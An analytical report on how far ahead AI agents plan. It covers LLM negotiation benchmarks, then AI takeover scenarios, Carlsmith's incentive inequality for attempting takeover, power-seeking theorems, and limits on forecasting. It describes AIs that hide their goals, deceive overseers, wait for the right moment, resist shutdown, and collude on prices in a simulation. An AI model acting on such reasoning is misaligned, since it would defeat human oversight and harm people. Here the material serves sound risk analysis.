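| | Baseline models | Mid-tier models | Flagship models | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations ending in agreement | 96.8% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Average rounds | 2.75 | 2.93 | 3.25 | 1.25 |
| Share of possible joint profit, ignoring delay | 91.0% | 96.4% | 98.9% | 100% |
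| Share of possible joint profit, counting delay | 65.4% | 68.0% | 65.3% | 96.4% |
| Negotiations ending in a loss-making contract | 19.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | None |

Under these rules, a deal reached in the third round keeps 81% of its value for a party with a discount factor of 0.9, but only 16% for a party with a factor of 0.4. Across all models, the negotiators lost 33.8% of the possible profit after discounting for delay. They lost 25.3% when both sides were patient and 38.8% when the shop was very impatient. Delay accounted for about 29 percentage points of the overall loss, and poor terms and failed talks accounted for the rest.

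The loss-making contracts have little to do with planning ahead. The models had instructions to refuse any deal that would lose them money, and checking this requires only the proposed contract. In 79% of the cases, the shop agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods. Most of the mistakes came from the two oldest models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, which do not work through a problem before answering. Gemini-2.5-Flash, the third baseline model, works through the problem first and made such a mistake in only 2.9% of its negotiations.

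### Why a good negotiator might take longer

The flagship models took the most rounds and found the most profitable contracts. Liang and Xu interpret this as a search in which the models try terms, learn from refusals and improve the next offer.

This can be sensible given the game's payoffs. The most profitable order is about 80 units for a high-demand shop and 40 for a low-demand one. When sellers opened, they proposed 60.5 units on average, close to the midpoint and wrong for both. An order of 60 forgoes roughly $370 of joint profit in either case, about 17% of what is available with high demand and 38% with low demand. If both sides have a discount factor of 0.9, another round reduces their profit by only 10%, so correcting the quantity is worth the wait. This is replanning based on new information from the other party's reply.

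But a seller who could work out the equilibrium would not need the extra round. Liang and Xu also varied how much GPT-5.2 reasoned before it acted. More reasoning led to quicker agreements and less loss from delay, while the contracts were about equally profitable. Apparently the model could do by reasoning some of the search it otherwise did through offers.

Hard bargaining also caused some of the delay. When GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, it held out 0.43 rounds longer than GPT-5-mini did with the roles reversed, and it earned $931 instead of $680. An extra round may therefore create value for both parties or just move it from one to the other. Outside the experiment, an exchange between two models takes seconds, so a firm might not care about two more rounds unless a person has to approve each offer.

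Like the people in the bargaining experiments, the models also split the profit more evenly than the equilibrium predicts. When the seller was much more patient, the shop received 40% of the profit, compared with a predicted share of about 13%. When the shop was much more patient, it received 71%, compared with a predicted share of about 91%.

Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, argue that first offers have too much influence on language models. In 100 simulated sales between copies of the same model, the opening price strongly predicted the final one, with a correlation of 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation alone does not show poor planning, since in Rubinstein's game the first offer is always the final price. It is more telling that sellers with quite different costs often opened at the same round figure, such as 50.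 Ríos and colleagues see this as a sign that the models use generic prices instead of working from their own circumstances.

### When every deal restricts the next

In these games, an offer binds nobody until someone accepts it, and the first acceptance ends the talks. A campaign of several deals is harder to plan because each deal affects which others remain possible. Benac, Ma and colleagues (2026) interviewed humanitarian negotiators and then built games that model such campaigns (*A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data*). They tested simple planning programs, not language models.

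Ten players take turns choosing a partner and proposing that one or both of them make certain commitments. Nobody can withdraw a commitment. Fifteen goals depend on various combinations of commitments, and each player may want, oppose or be indifferent to each goal. Players can see each other's preferences but receive their payoffs only at the end.

Some goals bring benefits in proportion to progress, while others bring none until every required commitment is in place. Suppose a pipeline must cross three countries. It can't carry gas until all three stretches are finished, so the first country to build spends money and gets no benefit until the others build theirs.

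The programs choose deals by estimating the value of a partly completed set of commitments. A myopic program counts only what the present commitments would be worth if the game stopped now. A cautious one assumes that the goals a player likes will come about anyway, so it counts a new commitment mostly as a risk. A third assumes that others will carry out credible threats, so it tries to secure progress early. In games where the players' interests often conflicted, the average change in total payoff, compared with no negotiation, was as follows.

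| Program | Balanced mix of liked and disliked goals | Mostly disliked goals, with traps | Mostly liked goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | +14 | −13 | +47 |
| Cautious | −14 | +12 | −261 |
| Expects threats | −34 | −197 | +54 |

A negative number means the players would have done better without negotiating. The traps were deals that looked attractive at first but led to large losses later. The cautious program was the only one of the three that came out ahead in the games with traps. Its two negative results, −14 and −261, are too uncertain to show that it did worse than no negotiation.

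In smaller games, Benac and colleagues could calculate the exact solution by backward induction. The programs' estimates generally got worse as more goals became all-or-nothing, and were worse when the players' interests conflicted. In large balanced games, two reinforcement-learning methods left the players about 45 points below the no-negotiation result, while the myopic program gained about 8. But the comparison favours the simple programs, because they had the full rules and payoffs, while the learning methods had only completed games and their final scores.

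Benac and colleagues also made five games from position papers written for a climate negotiation exercise. Most of the goals in these games were widely liked and rewarded in proportion to progress. The program that expected threats gained 27 points and the myopic one 19, a difference too small to be reliable with five games. Short-sightedness may do little harm in a negotiation where most steps are worth something by themselves.

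### Twenty negotiations with the same parties

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, studied language models that negotiate with the same parties repeatedly. Five agents negotiate over a project with five issues, such as budget and location, and four options for each, giving 1,024 possible deals. Each agent has private preferences and a minimum it should accept, and a proposal needs four of the five votes to pass. One agent secretly wants the talks to fail. A game lasts up to 15 rounds, and the same five agents play 20 games in a row, each about a different project.

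Every game contained a deal that met the minimum of all four honest agents and that they could pass without the saboteur. But when agents kept no record of earlier games, Gemini-2.5-Flash reached agreement in only 47.0% of games and Grok-4.1-Fast in 41.5%. The deals they reached took more than 12 rounds on average. Two of the four honest agents in these games had instructions to hold out for more than their minimum, which explains part of the difficulty in reaching agreement. In a second set of games with only one such agent, the rates were 36.5% for Gemini and 45.5% for Grok.

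The researchers then let the agents rate how much they trusted each other after every game and carry only those ratings into the next. By the fifth game of the first set, the honest agents ranked the saboteur as the least trustworthy party in 82.5% to 100% of their assessments. But the ratings alone did not reliably increase agreement.

Instructions on how to use the ratings helped Grok considerably. In the games with one hard bargainer, its agreement rate rose from 45.5% without any ratings to as much as 68.5% with ratings and instructions. The instructions might have worked by producing better ratings, so Sarker and colleagues also tested agents that had the instructions but used ratings formed without them. Their agreement rates were still 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points higher than those of agents with the same ratings and no instructions. The corresponding gains in the games with two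 hard bargainers were small and uncertain, and Gemini benefited much less than Grok.

Some of the mistakes appear in the agents' private reasoning. One agent overestimated what later rounds would bring, and refused an acceptable proposal in round 8 of 15 because it thought there was plenty of time to get something better. Others misjudged the current vote. They refused because they expected the saboteur to vote no and concluded that the deal would fail anyway, although it could have passed without that vote.

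### A year of running a business

Bargaining is one part of a much longer task in Vending-Bench 2, a test created by the company Andon Labs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes how a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The model negotiates with suppliers, some of them adversarial, while managing stock, prices, daily fees and disruptions. A run involves many millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model processes, and the main score is the average over five runs.

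In another simulation by Andon Labs, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email each other under pseudonyms. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, but this is a weak measure of how well it negotiates because the balance depends on stock control and pricing as much as bargaining.

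Undercutting a rival, like overfishing in the earlier quota example, raises profits at first but may reduce them later, so a seller that looks only a few days ahead would break the price agreement. But a seller with a longer plan might propose a minimum price so that its rivals would keep to it while it took their customers. Either kind of seller could therefore break the agreement, and telling them apart would require evidence of what the model expected its rivals to do.

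### Is length the problem?

The length of the 20-game sequence cannot explain the low agreement rates in Sarker and colleagues' experiment, because the rates were also low among agents that remembered nothing between games. For those agents, each game was a new negotiation of at most 15 rounds.

The number of parties matters more directly. When an honest agent proposes a deal and the saboteur refuses, the three other honest agents must all accept for it to pass. If each accepts half of the proposals that meet its minimum, all three will accept only 12.5% of the time. In the games with two hard bargainers, about 8% to 19% of proposals acceptable to every honest agent passed. Getting several agents to accept at once is like completing a plan with several dependent steps, except that agents can vote again after a failure. Twelve independent votes, each with a 12.5% chance of passing, would produce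 an agreement about 80% of the time. The real rate was lower, partly because many proposals did not meet everyone's minimum.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash, however, reached agreement in 94.5% of five-party games under the same rules without any trust ratings, and it almost never accepted less than its minimum. Cicero also coped with six other players, although it negotiated with each of them separately and did not need them all to agree. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, report success rates above 90% for two-party bargaining and only 4.2% for a task in which three parties divided resources. But they consider the three-party results unusable, so the difference is poor evidence that a third party makes agreement harder.

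Poor memory can't fully explain the difficulty either. Grok's agents had identified the saboteur and carried that knowledge into the next game, but they often failed to act on it until they received instructions. A longer record of past talks might help an agent that lacks information, but it would do less for one that misjudges how many votes a deal needs.

The best evidence that longer plans themselves cause problems comes from the binding-deal games. The programs could see every commitment and every player's preferences, so memory was not a factor, and the number of players stayed at ten. Their estimates still became less accurate as more goals gave no reward until complete. No language models took part, so it is uncertain how far this applies to them. A direct test would keep the parties the same, give the models a full record of the talks, and vary only how many binding deals had to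 come before the reward.

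## What planning do AI takeover scenarios assume?

Researchers can't run experiments on takeovers as they can with bargaining games, so evidence about the planning a takeover would need comes from written scenarios, mathematical models and history. Most of the scenarios unfold over years. But one involves no planning by anyone, and few of the others require an AI to plan the whole takeover in advance, because most stages give the AI something useful before the next begins.

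### Four scenarios

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), Ajeya Cotra imagines a company that trains a single powerful model, Alex, by rewarding it for doing well on many kinds of task. In the laboratory, Alex learns to plan creatively and to understand how it is trained. It always appears safe because that earns reward, and it deceives people when deception earns more. The company then puts many copies of Alex to work on scientific research. As technology changes faster than people can follow, their control over Alex weakens, and Alex attempts a takeover once it expects to succeed.

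Cotra assumes that the company races to build more powerful AI, that this way of training keeps working as models grow, and that the company takes only basic precautions against takeover. If all three hold, she thinks a takeover is more likely than not. She chose this scenario because it is easy to analyse, and she thinks it is very unlikely to happen in exactly this form.

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, whose AI systems come to do most of its research. In September 2027, the company's newest system, Agent-4, has goals of its own and hides them. Researchers detect signs of deception, the story leaks to a newspaper, and an oversight committee votes on whether to pause. The scenario then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes six to four to continue, Agent-4 designs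 its successor to share its goals, and AI wipes out humanity in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes six to four to pause, and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down.

In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2025) describes an AI that has no reason to hurry because it does not age. It makes itself useful in energy, finance, health care and government, and waits until people depend on it too heavily to resist.

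*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a loss of human control that no AI needs to intend. Companies, governments and individuals replace people with AI because it does the work better or more cheaply. Eventually the economy, culture and the state can run without human participation, which weakens the pressure on them to serve human interests.

| | Cotra | *AI 2027* (race ending) | Yampolskiy | Kulveit and colleagues |
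|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main stages | Training, wide deployment, weakening human control, takeover attempt | Automated research, hidden goals, a successor with the same goals, a deal between rival AIs, attack | Winning trust, growing human dependence, open dominance | AI replaces human work and judgement, institutions stop needing people, people lose influence |
| Calendar duration | Unspecified, but deployment transforms the world within a few years | About three years | Years or decades | Unspecified |
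| Covert phase | From training until the attempt | About three years, with signs of deception early on | Nearly the whole period | None |
| Fixed plan or improvised? | Mostly improvised, with the attempt left until success looks likely | Early aim, with later steps that depend on events | Early aim, flexible methods | No plan |
| Stages with alternatives | The timing of the attempt | Few at the committee vote, probably more afterwards | Many, since the AI can gain influence through several industries | Many, since human influence can erode in several institutions at once |

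The entries on planning involve some interpretation, because these authors describe what the AI does more fully than how it decides.

Alex, the AI, needs very little foresight for most of Cotra's story, because its good behaviour in the laboratory and its research after deployment both earn reward at once. Both also help prepare for a takeover, but Alex would have reason to do them anyway. Cotra also considers a takeover attempt that people stop in time. She assumes the company takes basic precautions, so it penalises Alex but keeps using it, which probably teaches Alex to wait for a better opportunity. Alex can therefore recover from a failed attempt unless the company deletes the model.

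Agent-4 has a harder problem because designing a successor that shares its goals pays off only later, and it has to do this before people replace it with something else. Its success also depends on a committee vote that two members could have reversed. In the race ending, the committee sees evidence of Agent-4's deception but continues anyway. A covert phase can therefore continue after partial exposure if the people who find out have strong reasons to carry on.

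In the same ending, the United States and China negotiate what looks like a peace agreement in 2029 with help from their AI systems, but the systems have actually struck a compromise between themselves. This settlement is one of the steps in the takeover, so an AI that was bad at bargaining might fail at that step.

*AI 2027* was written one period at a time, by asking what would happen next, without aiming at a particular ending. This shows that a story can reach a takeover through steps that each seemed plausible to its writers. It does not show that Agent-4 could take over without a plan, since writers who have no ending in mind can still depict a character who plans backwards from a goal. In a later variant, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two competitors only a month behind it. With more companies, a takeover could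 start in more places, but each AI must anticipate the other AIs as well as the humans.

Some authors argue that nobody can forecast how an AI would take over. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell the story of an escaped AI, but present it as only one of many ways events could go. The philosopher Nick Bostrom summarizes their thesis as the claim that if anyone builds artificial general intelligence, everyone dies. They compare the situation to playing a much stronger chess program, where the loser can predict the result but not the moves. TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* also presents its story as one of many possibilities, though it lists long-horizon planning among the AI's methods. People's inability to foresee the route is poor evidence about how far ahead the AI looks, since a chess program's moves surprise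 its opponent partly because the program has looked further ahead.

### When would an AI have reason to try?

Joe Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) sets out what a deliberate takeover attempt would require. Carlsmith assumes that the AI chooses its plan partly because it expects the plan to lead to takeover, and that this choice is rational from the AI's point of view.

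Some of his conditions concern the AI's abilities. It must be able to make plans, act on them, and keep to them well enough to finish. People often fail to keep to their plans, as when someone resolves to go to the gym every day and soon stops. The AI must also think of takeover as an option and understand how it might be done.

The AI must also care about outcomes in the world, far enough ahead to cover both the takeover and the use of the power afterwards. A takeover that takes more than five minutes, for example, would not help an AI fetch a coffee within five minutes. Carlsmith expects many takeover plans to need a good deal of patience, and he considers this a weak point in the usual arguments for AI risk. Companies will want AI that can make money over the next year, which is a reason to expect AI to care about the next year or so, but not much of a reason to expect it to care about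 the whole future.

The remaining conditions concern incentives. Carlsmith lists five factors: how much the AI would gain from power, how well it would do without a takeover, how strongly it objects to what it would have to do on the way, how bad failure would be, and how likely it is to succeed. A simple version puts them in one inequality. Let S be the value to the AI of a successful takeover, after subtracting whatever it dislikes about the means. Let F be the value of a failed attempt, B the value of its best peaceful alternative, and p the chance of success. An attempt is worthwhile if

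pS + (1 − p)F > B, or p > (B − F)/(S − F).

Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to an AI and a failed attempt is worth 0. An AI whose peaceful alternative is worth 50 needs at least a 50% chance of success to justify trying, and one whose alternative is worth 95 needs at least 95%. If failure is worth −100, perhaps because people would retrain the AI to oppose its present goals, the first AI needs at least a 75% chance. An AI that is fairly content with its peaceful alternative therefore needs a very reliable plan. For a plan of ten steps that each depend on the one before, a 95% chance of overall success requires about a 99.5% chance at each step.

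Carlsmith points out that the classic arguments avoid these complications by assuming AI so capable that it could take over easily and by many routes. Then p is close to 1, and a small gain is enough. The required length of the plan would hardly matter either, since an AI with many easy routes could pick a short one. A weaker AI with only a few routes would have to weigh every term in the inequality, and people could influence most of them.

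### A distant reward without a deep search

Suppose an agent earns 1 unit of reward per step. It could instead spend n steps gathering power, earning nothing, and then earn R units per step for ever. With a discount factor d, carrying on as before is worth 1/(1 − d), while gathering power is worth dⁿR/(1 − d). Gathering power pays if

dⁿ × R > 1.

If power multiplies the agent's reward by ten, the discount factor d has to exceed about 0.63 for seeking power to be worthwhile when the preparation takes 5 steps, and about 0.955 when it takes 50. Even an agent with a d of 0.955 is not very patient. Its effective horizon is about 22 steps, and it gives a reward 50 steps away only a tenth of the weight of an immediate one, which the tenfold increase in reward offsets.

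This inequality concerns the agent's goal horizon. The search depth the agent needs depends on its value function. At d = 0.96 and n = 50, carrying on is worth 25 units and gathering power about 32.5. An agent with an accurate value function would only have to look one step ahead, because it would know that a position one step into the preparation is worth about 33.8, or 32.5 after one step's discount, which is more than 25. An agent without a value function, which adds up only the rewards over the next N steps, would have to look at least 56 steps ahead before it preferred to gather power, even if it did not discount at all. This is because 10 × (N − 50) is greater than N only when N exceeds about 55.6.

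The same calculation applies to an AI whose task ends at step N, such as the one fetching coffee. If N is 55 or less, gathering power is not worthwhile. A better value function would change the short-sighted planner's choice but not the coffee-fetching AI's, because the correct value of anything after that AI's deadline is zero.

There are no past AI takeovers to learn from, so an AI would have to judge a half-finished one from other experience. It may be able to judge the value of money, computing power and influence, which are useful for so many purposes that it could learn their value from ordinary work and history books. As in the binding-deal games, it would be harder to judge the value of something that has no use until the last moment, such as a secret understanding with another AI to act at the same time.

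Waiting can require even less search than preparing. Suppose Yampolskiy's patient AI cares only about a successful takeover, and puts its chance of success at 40% this year and 50% next year. If d is the value it places on success a year from now relative to success today, waiting a year is better when d × 50% is more than 40%, so d must exceed 0.8. Once the chance has reached 90% and another year would add only one percentage point, d must exceed about 0.989. The AI might wait for decades while only ever comparing the current year with the next. Looking further ahead would not improve its decision as long as each year's proportional improvement is smaller than the last. This calculation leaves out the danger that people find the AI or a rival overtakes it in the meantime, which would be a reason to act sooner.

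### Do most goals reward power?

The tenfold reward was an assumption. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) tried to establish mathematically how common such incentives are. It defines the power of a position as how well an agent could do per step from there on if it acted perfectly, averaged over the different rewards it might be pursuing. Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever and can expect a reward of ½ per step. An agent that can settle in whichever of two states it prefers can expect ⅔, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

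Turner and colleagues' proofs work by swapping rewards between states. Imagine an agent that can either shut down or stay on and settle in one of two rooms, and that cares only about its long-run average reward. If the three outcomes are worth 3, 2 and 1 in some order, shutting down is best in two of the six possible orders. With 99 rooms, shutting down would be best in only 1% of the orders. They prove more generally that, whatever the initial rewards, at least as many rearrangements favour keeping options open as favour giving them up.

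An agent's patience affects these results. With a discount factor of 0, an agent considers only the next state, so it has no reason to prefer a door with many rooms behind it. Turner and colleagues' theorems about keeping options open hold for every discount factor, but only in environments with a strict kind of symmetry. Their result about avoiding shutdown covers many more environments, but applies to agents that care only about long-run average reward, which corresponds to a discount factor of 1. They only conjecture that agents with discount factors close to 1 would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

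All of these results concern agents that have finished planning and already act perfectly. The results do not show how far ahead an agent would have to look to discover that power was useful to it. Turner and colleagues also make no claim about when AI systems might seek power on a large scale.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that such theorems fall well short of predicting catastrophe. Even if power is useful for most goals, most agents may not pursue it, because agents have several goals at once. Thorstad would find more money useful, but he does not rob banks because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An argument for catastrophe has to show that many AIs would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and would accept that outcome to get it. Turner and colleagues' main result is instead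 that agents resist being turned off.

In one of his objections, a developer replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, an imaginary network of many harmless states that the AI can never leave, where it does things like counting sheep. If the network is big enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going in. If real AIs would go in, developers have an easy way to make them harmless. But they might not, because one kind of sheep-counting is much like another, and in that case the number of available states is a poor guide to what an AI will do.

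Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about an AI's likely goals by rearranging rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those two numbers swapped would be a robber, but Thorstad's upbringing did not give him one of the two arrangements at random, and an AI's training does not assign its goals at random either. Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They acknowledge that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but suspect that rewards that avoid harmful power-seeking may be hard to specify.

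This kind of objection seems to me to count most against the theorems, because everything depends on how training selects goals, which the theorems do not model. Thorstad's evidence about training is less convincing. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would consider giving tumours to everyone alive in order to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That is evidence against the old worry that an AI would be too crude to understand its instructions. But Cotra's Alex would have given the same answer, because it knows what people want to hear.

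### Conquest by improvisation

Before he worked on *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) that small groups have sometimes conquered large regions quickly with only modest advantages. These Spanish and Portuguese commanders had somewhat better technology and some diplomatic and strategic skill, but they knew too little about the places they invaded to have planned their campaigns in detail.

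Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. He fought the Tlaxcalans, then made allies of them. He entered the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, and took its ruler captive. When the governor of Cuba sent a larger force to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited most of its soldiers. In June 1520 the people of Tenochtitlan drove the Spaniards out, killing many of them. Cortés retreated to Tlaxcala, rebuilt his army and captured the city in August 1521. He could hardly have foreseen these events, but replanning as they happened worked well enough.

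*Precedents for the Unprecedented* also treats Portugal's expansion in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries as a precedent for AI. With modestly better ships, cannon and navigation, the Portuguese set up fortified trading posts along the coasts of Africa, Asia and Brazil, and forced much larger states to grant them monopolies. This expansion may have needed even less foresight, because a fort that controlled a shipping route could be profitable even if no more were built.

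Historians have several reasons to doubt that a few hundred Europeans defeated empires by outwitting them. Tens of thousands of indigenous allies fought in the siege of Tenochtitlan for their own reasons. Smallpox reached the city in 1520 and killed many of its people, including the new ruler. Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), argues that Cortés mostly followed methods the Spanish had developed over decades in the Caribbean, such as finding local allies and seizing the local ruler. He also stresses that the conquest was far from complete in 1521. The last independent Maya kingdom fell only in 1697.

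The famous cases are the ones that succeeded. A lesser-known expedition failed in Florida, where Pánfilo de Narváez, who had commanded the force sent to arrest Cortés, led about 300 men into the interior in 1528, and four survived.

Restall's point about method is the strongest objection to the case for improvisation. Conquistadors could manage with short plans because they had seen similar situations before, and an AI attempting the first takeover would not have. But if Cortés won largely by making agreements with the Aztecs' enemies, an AI that became good at bargaining would have some of what it needed to take power.

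Cortés also had no covert phase, since the Aztecs knew where he was and chose to receive him. When they turned on him, he could retreat to his allies in Tlaxcala. An AI that runs on other people's computers may have no such refuge. Carlsmith allows that some takeovers could begin with AI systems seeking only a little more freedom or a few more resources, as people often do, but he expects such systems to aim directly at takeover at some point. He notes that rebellions tend to be all or nothing. An AI could reach that point by improvising, but the takeover itself might still need careful preparation.

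### Losing control without a plan

Kulveit and colleagues' scenario needs no such step. They start from the fact that modern economies consist largely of people working for other people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers. Companies serve people's wants because people have money, and most people have money because they can do useful work. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies that keep their human staff lose business to companies that switch to AI. To make that switch, a company only has to plan as far ahead as its next financial results.

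Governments face similar pressures. States that live on oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they do not depend on them for taxes. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies could become less responsive too. If its police and soldiers were automated, it would have less reason to fear revolts or disobedience.

People might notice the problem and try to correct it, for example by having the state share out the profits from AI, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would move the problem elsewhere. Citizens would then depend on the state for their income while the state depended less on them, so they would need to trust it more while having less influence over it. Kulveit and colleagues still think that people can intervene, though they know of no concrete plan that would be likely to work.

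*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, with many agents contributing and no single defining event. It would not count as takeover-seeking under Carlsmith's definition, since nobody chooses a plan because it leads to takeover. It fits this report's definition of takeover only if "acting together" includes AI systems whose separate actions add up. The outcome for people would be much the same as in a deliberate takeover, because they could not take the power back.

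*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of accounts of gradual loss of control, observes that they explicitly or implicitly assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while human influence declines. If progress stalled while people still did much of the important work, the incentives that Kulveit and colleagues describe would weaken. Because the process is slow and largely visible, people would also have many chances to correct mistakes before the losses became permanent.

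Kulveit and colleagues give no dates, but they quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimated a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He assigned 40 of those 50 percentage points to the period between 2030 and 2040. These figures are his own judgement and do not come from a model.

They also cite a version of the scenario by Critch and Stuart Russell in which companies automate partly to complete deals faster, and come to prefer dealing with other automated companies. As these companies trade more among themselves, they depend less on human workers or customers. An AI that negotiated well but could not plan beyond the next contract would suit this economy, and would help bring it about by making automated trade more profitable.

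## Does looking further ahead pay when the world is unpredictable?

Looking further ahead helps only while a planner's predictions are better than guesses. If events soon become impossible to predict, a very intelligent planner may have little advantage in long-term strategy, even if it is far better than people at short tasks. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman used this idea in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) to argue that people could keep control of powerful AI. They are probably right that very long plans are overrated, but an AI that was better at short tasks might still win a long contest without a long-term plan.

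### Why foresight might run out

Barak and Edelman call a goal short-term if the result can be judged on its own merits, like a bridge design or a piece of software. Long-term goals, such as raising a country's GDP over a generation, require planning that spans long periods and involves many other agents. They assume for the sake of argument that AI will far outperform today's humans in many fields, and that some AI systems could carry out strategies lasting years.

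Even so, Barak and Edelman think people would have a good chance against such a system, because people would have AI tools too. They imagine two competing firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers. The first firm would dominate only if AIs with long-term goals were much more useful than AIs without them. They doubt this, mainly because they expect intelligence to make less difference as plans get longer.

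Suppose, for example, that a forecast scores 1 if it is perfect and 0 if it is no better than a simple rule, such as assuming that next year will be average. Suppose also that a strong forecaster keeps 90% of its score with each further step into the future, and a weaker one keeps 70%.

| Steps ahead | Strong forecaster | Weaker forecaster | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
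| 5 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The strong forecaster's advantage is largest about five steps ahead and almost gone by forty. Barak and Edelman cite related advice from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting. He tells forecasters to work on questions that are too hard for a rule of thumb but not for the best statistical models, and to skip the rest.

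More computing power may not extend a forecast's useful range by much. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once the error is 64 times its starting size. The forecast then stays useful for 12 days. Halving the starting error adds two days, and making it a thousand times smaller adds only about 20.

Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI to make a much better engineer than chief executive. An AI adviser could suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the company could check whether its share rose. An AI chief executive might propose a strategy like a queen sacrifice in chess, which makes sense only after considering a huge number of possible moves and replies. The board would have to trust the AI blindly, perhaps for years. Boards would probably refuse, but an AI planning a takeover would not ask anyone to approve its strategy.

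### Weather forecasts and Swedish executives

Weather is Barak and Edelman's main example of a system that can be predicted only a limited time ahead. Technology has greatly improved weather forecasts, but their accuracy still falls steeply as they extend further into the future, and heavy computation helps most with forecasts days to weeks ahead. Barak and Edelman think economic forecasting follows the same pattern. Political forecasting may too. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the accuracy of the experts in Tetlock's earlier research fell towards chance about five years out.

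However, a planner, unlike a weather forecaster, can act to make the future more predictable. A manufacturer that needs steel in two years can sign a contract for it now instead of guessing the price. An AI that controlled a power station would have less need to predict the electricity market. Weather forecasts show how quickly predictions fail when nobody intervenes, so they probably overstate the difficulty of planning ahead for an agent with a lot of influence.

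The other evidence concerns people. Swedish men took cognitive tests when they entered the army, and Dal Bó and colleagues compared the scores of those who later entered various occupations. Barak and Edelman reproduce the results, including these:

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |
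| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |

Barak and Edelman argue that executives and politicians make longer-term decisions than doctors, yet score lower on cognitive tests and earn more. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1% of scorers, about three standard deviations above the mean.

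This is weak evidence about planning. Medical schools select students largely by academic results, and voters do not choose politicians this way, so doctors would score higher than politicians even if intelligence were equally useful in both jobs. It is also unclear which jobs have longer horizons. One reader of Barak and Edelman pointed out that many companies focus on the next quarter and many politicians on the next election. Mathematicians may follow a plan for decades. For example, Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman used it to complete the proof.

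The scores also rise with firm size. Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer's *Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (2018) used Swedish army tests too and found that the chief executives of large companies had about the same cognitive ability as doctors. Its definition of a large company was much stricter than 250 employees.

Leaders' average intelligence score can be modest even if more intelligence is useful at every level. Suppose leadership depended equally on sixteen unrelated traits, and companies chose the top 0.1% of people by their total. Those people would average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean overall but only about 0.84 on each trait, close to the figure for executives of the larger Swedish firms. More intelligence would still make any of them a better leader. But an AI that was ten standard deviations above the mean in intelligence and average in everything else would be only 2.5 standard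 deviations above the mean overall, so the chosen humans would still be better leaders. The number sixteen is invented, and an AI might also excel at some of the other traits, such as persuasion. We can't tell from the Swedish data what would happen so far outside the human range.

### When early advantages grow

Some critics of the essay reject the comparison with chaotic systems such as the weather. In a chaotic system that keeps returning to the same range of conditions, the effects of a small early difference eventually become impossible to tell from chance. Wealth and technology do not keep returning to the same range, at least over the periods that matter here. They have grown for centuries, so an early advantage can last or increase.

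Suppose one company grows by 7% a year and another of the same size by 5%. After thirty years the first is about 76% larger. Its managers only had to make slightly better decisions each year than their competitors did, without foreseeing anything that happened in the thirtieth year.

A defender of Barak and Edelman could answer that steady growth is easy to predict with a simple rule, so a sophisticated forecaster still has no advantage at long range. That seems correct about forecasting, but only one of the companies can achieve 7% growth, even though both can predict that it beats 5%. If a more capable AI consistently makes better short-term decisions, the benefits could accumulate over decades even though nobody can forecast that far ahead.

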